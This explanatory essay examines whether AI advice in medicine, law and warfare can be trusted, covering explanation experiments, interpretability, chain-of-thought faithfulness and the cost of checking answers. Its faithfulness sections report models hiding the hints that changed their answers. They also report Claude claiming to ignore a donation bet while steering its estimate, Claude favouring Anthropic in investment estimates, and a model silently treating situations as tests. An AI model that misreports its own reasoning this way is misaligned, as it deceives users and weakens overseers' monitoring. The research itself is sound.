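*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, makes the best-known case against demanding explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without a full account of why it helps. They can do this responsibly because trials show what the drugs do. Many treatments backed by convincing theories have also turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that patients should care more about whether someone has carefully tested a system than whether anyone can explain it.

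If he is right, insisting on explanations can lead to deaths. Sullivan writes that many AI researchers believe the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain, although he doubts that opaque models always perform better. Where accuracy and explainability do conflict, a hospital that chooses the explainable system will misdiagnose some patients whom the more accurate one would have diagnosed correctly.

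The main reply is that a trial result may not carry over to new conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues gave an example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models, none of them a language model, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real in the hospital data because doctors sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

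Testing on more data from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the rule did predict who survived. The researchers noticed it because they could read that model's rules. They also had a more accurate neural network, the type of system that includes language models. They had good reason to distrust it, since they couldn't see what other rules like this it had learned, and they decided not to use it on patients.

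London's comparison is also harder to apply to language models than to most medical software. A company can replace its model a few weeks after a trial ends, whereas aspirin keeps the same ingredient. People can also ask a language model anything in any words, while a drug trial tests a fixed dose for a particular condition. In the British experiment described earlier, models did well when researchers gave them the full scenario but were much less useful to members of the public.

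This is consistent with London's argument, which calls for testing a system in the conditions where people will use it. It also means that a high score on a medical exam is a poor substitute for such a test. Military staff face a harder problem, because nobody can run a randomised trial of a model's advice in a major war before the war happens.

### Does an explanation improve judgment or only acceptance?

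People usually tell researchers that transparency would help. In *From keywords to semantics*, Halstead, Green and colleagues (2025) held focus groups about language models with 27 people who use research data. Participants expected the models to save them time but named biased data, unreliable results and a lack of trust as barriers. The researchers conclude that transparency could overcome these barriers. Their questions were somewhat leading, since one asked what information participants would want to know that results were valid. The task was finding datasets, so little was at stake.

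In some groups, people who know more about AI trust it more. A pilot study, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), found that people with more AI knowledge and experience rated an automated decision as more trustworthy (r = 0.48). If that figure is right, differences in knowledge and experience account for about 23% of the variation in trust. But the reported statistics imply that the study had only about 60 participants, and the correlation may arise because people who like AI learn more about it. The West Point cadets, by contrast, knew more about AI than the civilians and were more sceptical of its accuracy.

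Experiments that give an explanation to some people and not to others are better evidence. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, some learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, the announcement of the results in November 2026, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

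| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

These changes are large for a short explanation, but they moved people from distrust to a roughly neutral view, and participants still leaned towards appealing. The announcement doesn't specify what kind of AI the court had used.

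The explanations may have increased trust in the process mainly by making people feel that the court was taking them seriously, rather than by making the AI less opaque. Feeling respected was the strongest link between explanation and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. This is an estimate from participants' own answers, since the study did not vary respect separately. If it is correct, a courteous letter might have much of the same effect without explaining how the AI works.

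The results also don't show that explanations helped people judge whether a ruling was sound. To test that, the researchers would have needed both sound and flawed rulings, to see whether explanations discouraged appeals against the sound ones and encouraged appeals against the flawed ones. Suppose 20 of 100 rulings are wrong and explanations cut appeals from 60 to 45 regardless of merit. Courts would hear 12 fewer appeals against sound rulings, but people would also appeal only 9 of the wrong rulings, down from 12.

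Many people think explanations should help them challenge a decision. One participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal," and others valued explanations as a way to catch errors, such as wrong data behind a credit score. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that litigants should get explanations so that they can contest court decisions and have errors corrected. In the Dublin experiment, however, explaining how the AI works in general reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as explaining the particular result, although only the second explanation could have given a litigant something specific to dispute.

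An innocent reading is also possible, because an explanation may show you that you have no reason to appeal, as another participant in *A cold, technical decision-maker* pointed out. That could have happened in Dublin only if the imagined ruling was sound.

Other experiments suggest that explanations matter less than what people think of the result. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges, and that making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. But the gap had more to do with how accurate and thorough people believed each judge was. Pfeuffer and colleagues tested 929 people, varying how transparent an AI was about allocating resources and whether its decision favoured the participant. A favourable decision was the strongest single predictor of trust. The Dublin experiment could not detect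 this effect because every participant lost.

In all these studies, people only imagined being subject to the decision. In a review for the Nuffield Foundation, *Artificial intelligence & justice*, Sargeant (2026) found no research on how people in Britain respond when AI has played a part in their own case. Someone who could lose their home may read an explanation much more closely than someone filling in a survey.

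The most direct test of judgment comes from policing. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two experiments on predictive policing software, which was not a language model. The researchers compared several types of explanation with no explanation and measured whether people trusted the system when they should. None of the explanations made a difference in either experiment. A hybrid type led expert users to say they trusted the system more, but it didn't improve their decisions.

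The researchers suggest that users may have felt they understood the system whatever explanation they saw. If so, they had the same illusion of understanding about a machine that Cadario and colleagues found people have about doctors. As the quotation in the paper's title suggests, people may also distrust a system because they think it is fundamentally biased. Explaining how the system works won't remove that reason for distrust, and a clear explanation might confirm it.

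### What researchers can see inside a model

Research into a model's internal workings is separate from explanations for users, and it has made progress. Even experts can't fully explain how a model produces an answer. Interpretability researchers work on this problem by studying activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and trying to work out what they represent.

For years the interpretability team at Anthropic hoped to explain the company's models completely. That has proved difficult, though translating activations into text has gone better. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) described a similar change at Google DeepMind.

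*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate activations, the numbers a model computes internally, into text. The method starts with two copies of the language model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method picked up cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning one in its output.

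The descriptions can mislead because training rewards the reconstruction whether or not the text is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improvement to a different tool, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. They ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

These tools would be of limited use to a doctor deciding whether to believe one answer. A description might show that the model had encoded the patient's occupation, the sort of detail Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether the occupation had influenced the diagnosis, or whether it should have. A model can also simply be wrong about a dose, in which case its activations may match its answer perfectly, giving no sign of the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues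 released their tools for several open models, which a hospital could run itself, but only the developer can look inside a closed model.

Doctors could benefit indirectly if developers used such tools to flag answers that may be wrong. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them. These monitors are meant to catch misbehaviour, not wrong diagnoses, and Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. If a model got 90 cases in 100 right, a monitor for medical errors that flagged half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones would flag 14 answers, 5 of them wrong. About 36% of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with 6% of the rest, so a doctor would know which answers to check most carefully.

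Such a warning can come from outside the model. The traffic light that improved doctors' scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial used ratings from three other language models, and the doctors learned nothing about how ChatGPT had reached its recommendations.

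## Can people rely on the reasons a model gives?

A language model can explain its answers in fluent prose, but its explanations often leave out things that influenced the answers. People therefore can't rely on an explanation to show how the model reached an answer, though they can rely on it as an argument if they are able to check it. In experiments, explanations generally made people more willing to accept a model's answers, sometimes including wrong ones.

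### An explanation is more generated text

When a doctor asks a language model why it suggested pneumonia, the model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text. Its training data contain many explanations of pneumonia diagnoses, so it can produce a clear and convincing one whatever led to the suggestion. The explanation may not match the computation behind the diagnosis, so the doctor cannot rely on it to learn how the model reached that diagnosis.

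Many recent models also write out step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. This is more likely to reflect the model's real reasoning than an explanation written after the answer, because the model uses the text it has already written to work out what comes next. But a chain of thought can omit something that affected the answer, or include steps that didn't affect it.

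Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. Faithfulness is separate from correctness, because a model can accurately describe bad reasoning or give a sound argument that played no part in producing its answer.

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

Nobody can read a model's reasons directly from its parameters, so researchers plant an influence and see whether the explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a standard version of this test:

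1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for example B.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches to C and mentions only chemistry in its reasoning, the explanation is unfaithful. Passing the test is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a model that mentions the hint may still leave out influences that weren't part of the test.

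Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always A. Prompts biased in ways like this lowered models' accuracy by up to 36 percentage points, and the models' explanations justified the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. Even so, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%.

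Young ran the test on 12 models, most of them released since then. The written hints changed the answer in about a third of runs, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of those. This rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models. It was 79% for a leaked answer key, 54% for the professor's opinion, and only 36% for a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

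These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost double Anthropic's, and he suggests his more explicit hints are one reason. When he classified the same responses differently, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%. The tests are good evidence that models omit influences, but weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary use.

A person who reads only the final answer may learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 88% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. Young thinks the models systematically suppress mention of the hint. But the models were asked to select one option, so many final answers may have been too short to mention it.

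### Newer models and subtler influences

Hint tests reveal less about the latest models, which often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked for influences from the models' own preferences. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was not. In other runs, the researchers swapped the two causes. They set the threshold at the model's usual median estimate, so the estimates of a model that ignored the donations would favor the good cause about half the time.

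Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro landed on the good side about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Nobody can tell from one estimate whether the bet affected it, but the totals show how many it must have affected. If 90 of 100 estimates are on the good side, the bet must have influenced about 80, with the other 20 split evenly between the two sides. If fewer than 80 explanations disclose the influence, some of the rest must be unfaithful.

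Gemini's reasoning often showed that it was aiming for the good side. Claude's reasoning often included claims that it was ignoring the bet and giving an honest estimate, even as it revised the figure until it reached the good side. The researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning for most of the commercial models. They also examined Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and found it less faithful than the summaries.

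In a more realistic test, users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years and mentioned a company they might invest in. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely its effect on the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. Betley and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results, partly because they developed most of the tests on Claude. They also note that many of the biases were small and that none of the tests involved high-stakes tasks in real use.

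Influences are harder to spot in a model's reasoning when they arrive indirectly. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when a software tool supplied the information than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from material such as emails than when a summary stated it. This matters for decision support systems that search patient records or intelligence reports, because much of what influences their answers arrives through such tools.

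In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) found that irrelevant details, such as a patient's remark that Mercury was in retrograde, also shifted models' ratings of job candidates and of patients in medical triage. They gave the models' reasoning to another language model and told it which detail to look for. It detected the influence in 46% of the hiring cases and 42% of the medical ones. A doctor who didn't know which detail to look for would probably do worse.

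### What explanations do to the people who read them

An unfaithful explanation could still be useful if it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions.

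| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full chain of thought | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Explanation of why the answer is right | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, chains of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by only about 4 points. Palod and colleagues conclude that both persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures don't support this for chains of thought.

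The researchers also define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47% among people who saw no explanation and between 41% and 44% in the other groups. By this measure, every type of explanation helped a little.

The experiment is too small to support strong conclusions. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points, and the main results include no significance tests. Showing people arguments for and against the answer looks promising because they accepted the fewest wrong answers that way, but this could also be due to chance. The clearest result is that people judged the answers poorly under every condition, given that guessing would have been right half the time.

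*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, which gives better evidence that explanations can increase reliance on wrong answers. In it, 308 people answered difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers showed each of Theta's answers with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations, half of which were for wrong answers.

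| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People often agreed with wrong answers, partly because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own. Explanations made people more likely to agree with an answer whether it was right or wrong, while sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones.

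Explanations would look better if the model were usually right. If Theta had been right nine times in ten, and people had responded to its right and wrong answers just as they did, adding an explanation would have raised their score from about 63% to 72%, even though it made them slightly worse at rejecting errors. The whole gain would have come from following a good model more often, as in the earlier example of 100 cases.

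Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers exposed the error by contradicting themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People relied on these three answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

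Even a sensible explanation can mislead people if the model lacks important information. In Chen, Gao and Liang's *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people made simulated hiring decisions with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see each candidate's score for personality fit, the most important factor, and the researchers told them the model could not. They still agreed with the model in about 81% of cases when they saw its reasoning, compared with 77% when they did not. Seeing the personality scores improved people's accuracy by 18 percentage points when the reasoning was hidden, but by only 15 when they read the longest version of the reasoning. The effect is modest, but doctors and officers often have relevant information that a model lacks.

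Explanations can also be deliberately misleading. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones.

### Checking an argument whatever its origin

The main objection to worrying about faithfulness is that an argument can be good whatever produced it. If a model writes a valid proof, the theorem is true even if the model first guessed it. Rejecting an argument merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. On this view, a doctor or judge needs to know only whether the stated reasons support the answer, not whether they are the model's real reasons.

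People can judge a model's answer by its stated reasons when those reasons are enough to settle the question. Suppose a model calculates that a child who weighs 20 kg needs 300 mg of a drug, at 15 mg per kilogram. A nurse can check the child's weight, the recommended dose and the multiplication. If all three are right, the calculation is right, whatever else influenced the model. The calculation doesn't show whether the child should have the drug at all.

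Written reasoning is also more likely to be faithful when a problem takes many steps. A model does a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it writes, so on a long problem it may have to write down intermediate results and use them. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested this with everyday choices, such as which airline to fly with. In one version, the prompt mentioned in passing that an airline had treated its workers badly. In another, the model had to connect a series of facts about contractors to work this out. The monitoring model detected the influence in 12% of cases in the simple version and 51% in the harder one. The most capable models needed longer chains of facts before they had to write the steps down, so this advantage may shrink as models improve.

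The objection fails when the answer depends on how much weight each reason gets. Suppose a job candidate scores 7 out of 10 for experience and 4 for education, and needs a weighted average of 5.5 to get an interview. If experience counts for 60%, the candidate scores 5.8 and gets the interview. If it counts for 40%, the candidate scores 5.2 and does not. A model could justify the first decision by praising the experience and the second by criticising the education. Both reasons would be true, but they wouldn't explain why the weights differed.

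Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found this pattern in simulated decisions about jobs, loans and university places. They gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one respect. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the rejected application, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the approved one. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, its reasoning cited religion only 12% of the time.

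A loan officer who checked either explanation against the file might find nothing false in it. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. The same problem would limit appeals against the rulings of a court that used a language model. A higher court could check whether the stated reasons were lawful, but not whether they had led to the ruling.

Readers also find it harder to notice what an argument leaves out than to notice a contradiction in it. In Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 people read a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was acceptable. The model was a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. When the researchers inserted a contradiction, 69% of readers reported an error. When they removed an important step or fact, only 39% did. When the reasoning had no error,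 16% still reported one. People were also less likely to report errors when the reasoning sounded confident. Checking a model's reasoning also takes time and expertise.

Human experts don't always give their real reasons either, and may not know them. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. Unfaithful explanations alone therefore don't justify preferring a human. A model is easier to test in one respect, because an organisation can give it the same application twice with a single detail changed, whereas a loan officer would probably remember the first version.

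### Do people distrust a model's reasons?

People are right to distrust a model's reasons as evidence of what influenced its judgment, for example when they want to rule out bias in a hiring decision or a ranking of targets. But it is a mistake to reject a calculation or proof for this reason if one can check it. A doctor can often verify the individual facts a model gives for a diagnosis, but those facts may not be the only things that affected its conclusion.

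People somewhat distrust the reasons, but their distrust doesn't follow this distinction. In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers' average trust in the system was 3.2 on a seven-point scale even when the reasoning contained no planted error. Removing an important step lowered it to 2.9, and adding a contradiction lowered it to 2.3. Trust was closely associated with whether readers agreed with the model's verdict (r = 0.82), so some may have judged the reasoning by its conclusion.

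Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When participants said the chain of thought had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it had not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Their distrust of unhelpful reasoning was therefore useful in this experiment, but they may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they already doubted the answer.

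But people were poor at recognising which explanations showed how the model had worked. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided explanations had helped them understand this, compared with 57% for the chains of thought. A different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, using only the question and the answer, so those explanations could not have described how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

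People in these experiments seem to have judged explanations by how convincing they were. None of the experiments measured whether participants believed the stated reasons were the real ones, and few participants were probably experts making decisions in their own field. Models' unfaithful explanations are a good reason to be wary of their judgments, but there is little evidence that people are wary for this reason.

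## Why is a model's answer hard to check before acting on it?

A nurse who can check a dose calculation has little need to trust the model that produced it. But many answers take money, time or expertise to check, and some errors become apparent only when it is too late to act differently. A person can reasonably hesitate over such advice even with no particular doubts about AI.

### From a citation to a plan of attack

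An answer's verification cost is the time, expertise and money needed to find out whether it is right before acting on it. This cost varies enormously between answers worded with equal confidence.

| The model's answer | How to find out whether it is right | When the result comes |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | Look up the case | Within minutes |
| A legal analysis | Pay a lawyer to read the cases and test the argument | After hours or days |
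| A diagnosis that no test can settle | See how the patient responds to treatment | After acting |
| A course of action | Compare it with the plans the commander rejected | Never |

One answer often contains several claims, some harder to check than others. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists. Lawyers who filed invented citations evidently skipped this check. To find out whether the case supports the argument, the lawyer has to read it. The lawyer learns whether the argument persuades the judge only at the hearing, and nobody will ever know whether a different argument would have done better.

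Even the results of acting on a model's answer can mislead. A patient who recovers on antibiotics may have had a virus and would have recovered without them. The problem is worse with military plans. A plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and a commander who wins by attacking from the north doesn't learn whether an attack from the south might have won with fewer deaths.

### When a check pays for itself

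A check that would catch any error and prevent the whole loss is worth making if it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by the loss the error would cause.

If a mistake would cost $1,000,000 and a check costs $500, checking saves money on average as long as the chance of error is above 500 ÷ 1,000,000, or 0.05%, which means until the model is right 99.95% of the time. A model that is right 99% of the time would be impressive at most jobs, but acting on its answers without checking them would lose an average of $10,000 per decision, or 20 times the price of the check.

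The table gives the reliability a model needs before checking stops being worthwhile.

| Loss from an error | With a $5 check | With a $500 check |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 99.5% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 99.995% | 99.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.9995% | 99.95% |

Refusing to act on an unchecked answer when the stakes are high is therefore consistent with thinking highly of the model.

Real checks also miss errors. If a $500 check finds only half of them, it prevents half as much loss, and in the million-dollar case it is worth its cost only when the model is less than 99.9% accurate, rather than 99.95%. The rule requires an estimate of the loss, and people disagree about how to put a price on a life or a lost battle. They rarely need a precise figure, because almost any plausible one would justify a cheap check.

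A model may not save time if its answers take long to check. Say a lawyer needs two hours to write an analysis herself, and the model's version is wrong one time in ten. If she can check it in half an hour and rewrites it when it is wrong, she spends 0.7 hours on average and saves 1.3. If checking takes two hours, she spends 2.2 hours on average and would have been quicker without the model. The model is then useful only if it improves her work, perhaps by finding a precedent she would have missed. A professional may therefore ignore a fairly accurate model because it doesn't save her any time.

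### How long a track record has to be

People trust a thermometer without checking every reading because thermometers have a long record of being right. People could come to trust a model in the same way, but for high-stakes decisions its record would have to be very long.

If a model has the same chance p of being wrong in each case, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting n cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, this is about 5%. So if a model makes no errors in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

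A perfect score on 100 cases therefore leaves room for an error rate of 3%. With $1,000,000 at stake, a check could still be worth $30,000. The $500 check no longer pays for itself once the model is 99.95% accurate. Demonstrating that accuracy takes about 3 ÷ 0.0005 = 6,000 trials without an error, or about 9,500 with one error.

Someone also has to know the right answer in each of those trials. At $500 a check, the record costs $3 million, although an organisation following the rule above would pay for those checks anyway, and it can stop once the record is long enough. The record can then replace further expensive checks, but it can include only answers that somebody has scored. Nobody can score a course of action against the alternatives, so a course of action never adds to the record.

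The trials must also resemble future cases, or a long record can support a dangerous rule, like the one about asthma in the pneumonia example. When a model is replaced by a new version, the old version's 6,000 successes are only indirect evidence about the new one.

### Thirty days to adopt a new model

Under its January 2026 *AI Acceleration Strategy*, the Pentagon must adopt frontier models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June also directs the department to deploy new models within a month.

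Running 6,000 trials in 30 days means 200 a day. That is feasible when there is an answer key, as there might be for naming vehicles in old photographs, but not when officers have to judge each answer, as with a plan for defending a port. The Pentagon also has more models to test, because in May it went from one authorised AI supplier to eight on its most highly classified networks. Kane and Chaudhry write that it has not expanded its evaluation staff and infrastructure to match. The June memorandum makes assurance, meaning evidence that a system is reliable and controllable, one of its four pillars, but doesn't name an office to provide it or direct any money to it.

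The rule is less reckless if adoption means only that staff may use the model. They could draft letters with it from the first day while still checking anything important. The rule becomes dangerous if commanders treat the department's approval as a reason to stop checking.

Kane and Chaudhry think rushed evaluation will defeat its own purpose, because operators learn not to trust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then work around it. They also warn that operators will defer too much to fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. An operator who doesn't know where a model fails has no good way to decide which answers to doubt, and so may trust the model too little or too much.

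### Why military advice is especially hard to check

Secrecy makes military models hard to test realistically. The best test data are classified, and getting new software certified for a classified network can take months, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force therefore ran its battle management experiment on unclassified approximations. Results on substitute data are weaker evidence of how a tool will perform on real data.

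Secrecy also limits which models an analyst can use, since the most capable ones usually run on a company's servers. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system for the Brazilian Air Force around smaller language models that run without an internet connection. It searches the official manuals and gives a reference for each answer. On a ten-question test about electronic targets such as radars, it scored 8 out of 10, matching the four human analysts, and took 7 minutes, while they averaged 26.5. Ten questions and four analysts are far too few to establish reliability, and none of the analysts worked with the system. The references are the promising part, because an analyst can check an answer against one page instead of searching through hundreds. This lets the analyst confirm what the manual requires, but not whether the object in a photograph is a radar.

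Enemies also try to cause errors. In the Second World War, an American unit used inflatable tanks to make German observers think they saw an armoured force. A decoy that fools a model once can fool it at every site where the enemy places one, so the errors aren't independent and the rule of three doesn't apply. A good record can even increase the risk, because it gives an enemy more reason to find out which features the model relies on.

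Major wars are also too rare to supply thousands of similar cases. Training exercises can supply more, but their scenarios are only as realistic as their designers' guesses about the next war.

Finally, checking takes time. If a missile launcher will move within ten minutes, the chance to destroy it will be gone before an hour-long check is finished. The rule for when a check is worthwhile still holds, but it must also count whatever is lost by waiting. Sometimes acting on an unchecked answer is the better choice. Steven Feldstein, the former official who criticised the Iran campaign's emphasis on speed, told O'Connor that operators get extremely little time to review the intelligence behind a target, and that mistakes will follow.

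### How experiments have scored military plans

Nobody can run the same battle twice, so researchers score plans on paper. In autumn 2025 the US Air Force gave the same planning problems to AI tools from six companies and to personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from organising an airstrike to protecting a drifting warship. Breaking Defense describes the tools as generative AI but doesn't specify whether they were language models. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's. People took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster.

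The comparison favoured the best tool in several ways. The scenarios were deliberately outside the participants' training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' experience. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people, who were working under pressure, forgot parts of them. The company behind the winning tool had reworked all the spreadsheets and text beforehand so its software could read them. Picking the best of six tools after seeing the scores also tends to exaggerate how good it is. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

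Even so, the result counts against accepting a colleague's plan unchecked while insisting on checking the machine's, since on these figures the human plans needed checking far more. The best tool's plans needed it too, because about 3 in 100 were not valid. A valid plan may still not be a good one, and the score doesn't measure whether a better plan existed or how the enemy would have responded.

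*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared a briefing produced with language-model agents to one produced without them. At the US Army Command and General Staff College, 14 students analysed a mission in the usual way while two others used a set of agents, each with its own job, such as assessing the enemy. The pair finished in two hours and the larger group in about five, so the work took roughly 4 person-hours instead of 70. The pair's briefing scored 60% for "equivalence" to the larger group's, or 90% without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw.

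This score measures how closely the AI's briefing resembled the students', not how good it was. If both briefings overlooked the same threat, the omission would count as a match, and if the AI's briefing included something the students had missed, it could score lower. Weist and Kepley thought the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer than the students'. They also found that it left out items such as risk assessments, which they traced to gaps in the instructions they had given the agents. Because the study compared only one team on each side, its result is best read as a demonstration.

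Student officers at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model during four planning exercises in 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) reports that they used it most during early analysis and when working outside their own specialty. An artillery officer was much keener to consult it when playing a logistics or information planner than when planning artillery. The college did not score the plans, so nobody knows whether using the model this way helped.

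The pattern is sensible but risky. The officer gains most from advice on a subject he knows little about, because his own answer would be poor, but he is also least able to notice when that advice is wrong. He could easily spot errors in a subject he knew well, but students often found that the model told them nothing new about their own fields.

When planning gets faster, checking becomes a larger share of the work. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental generative AI tool that is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. If a staff then needs three hours to examine each plan, the examination takes up nearly all the planning time, and a commander in a hurry can save time only by cutting it short.

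### What human approval meant at Minab

Armed forces often answer such worries by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Oliverio reported that critics at the congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted this is enough, because AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate. A person who approves a target in less time than it takes to check it adds no new information about whether the target is correct.

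The most often cited case is the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children. Early reports gave higher totals. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials.

The best-supported cause is outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary investigation described by The New York Times (2026). The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error was probably the cause.

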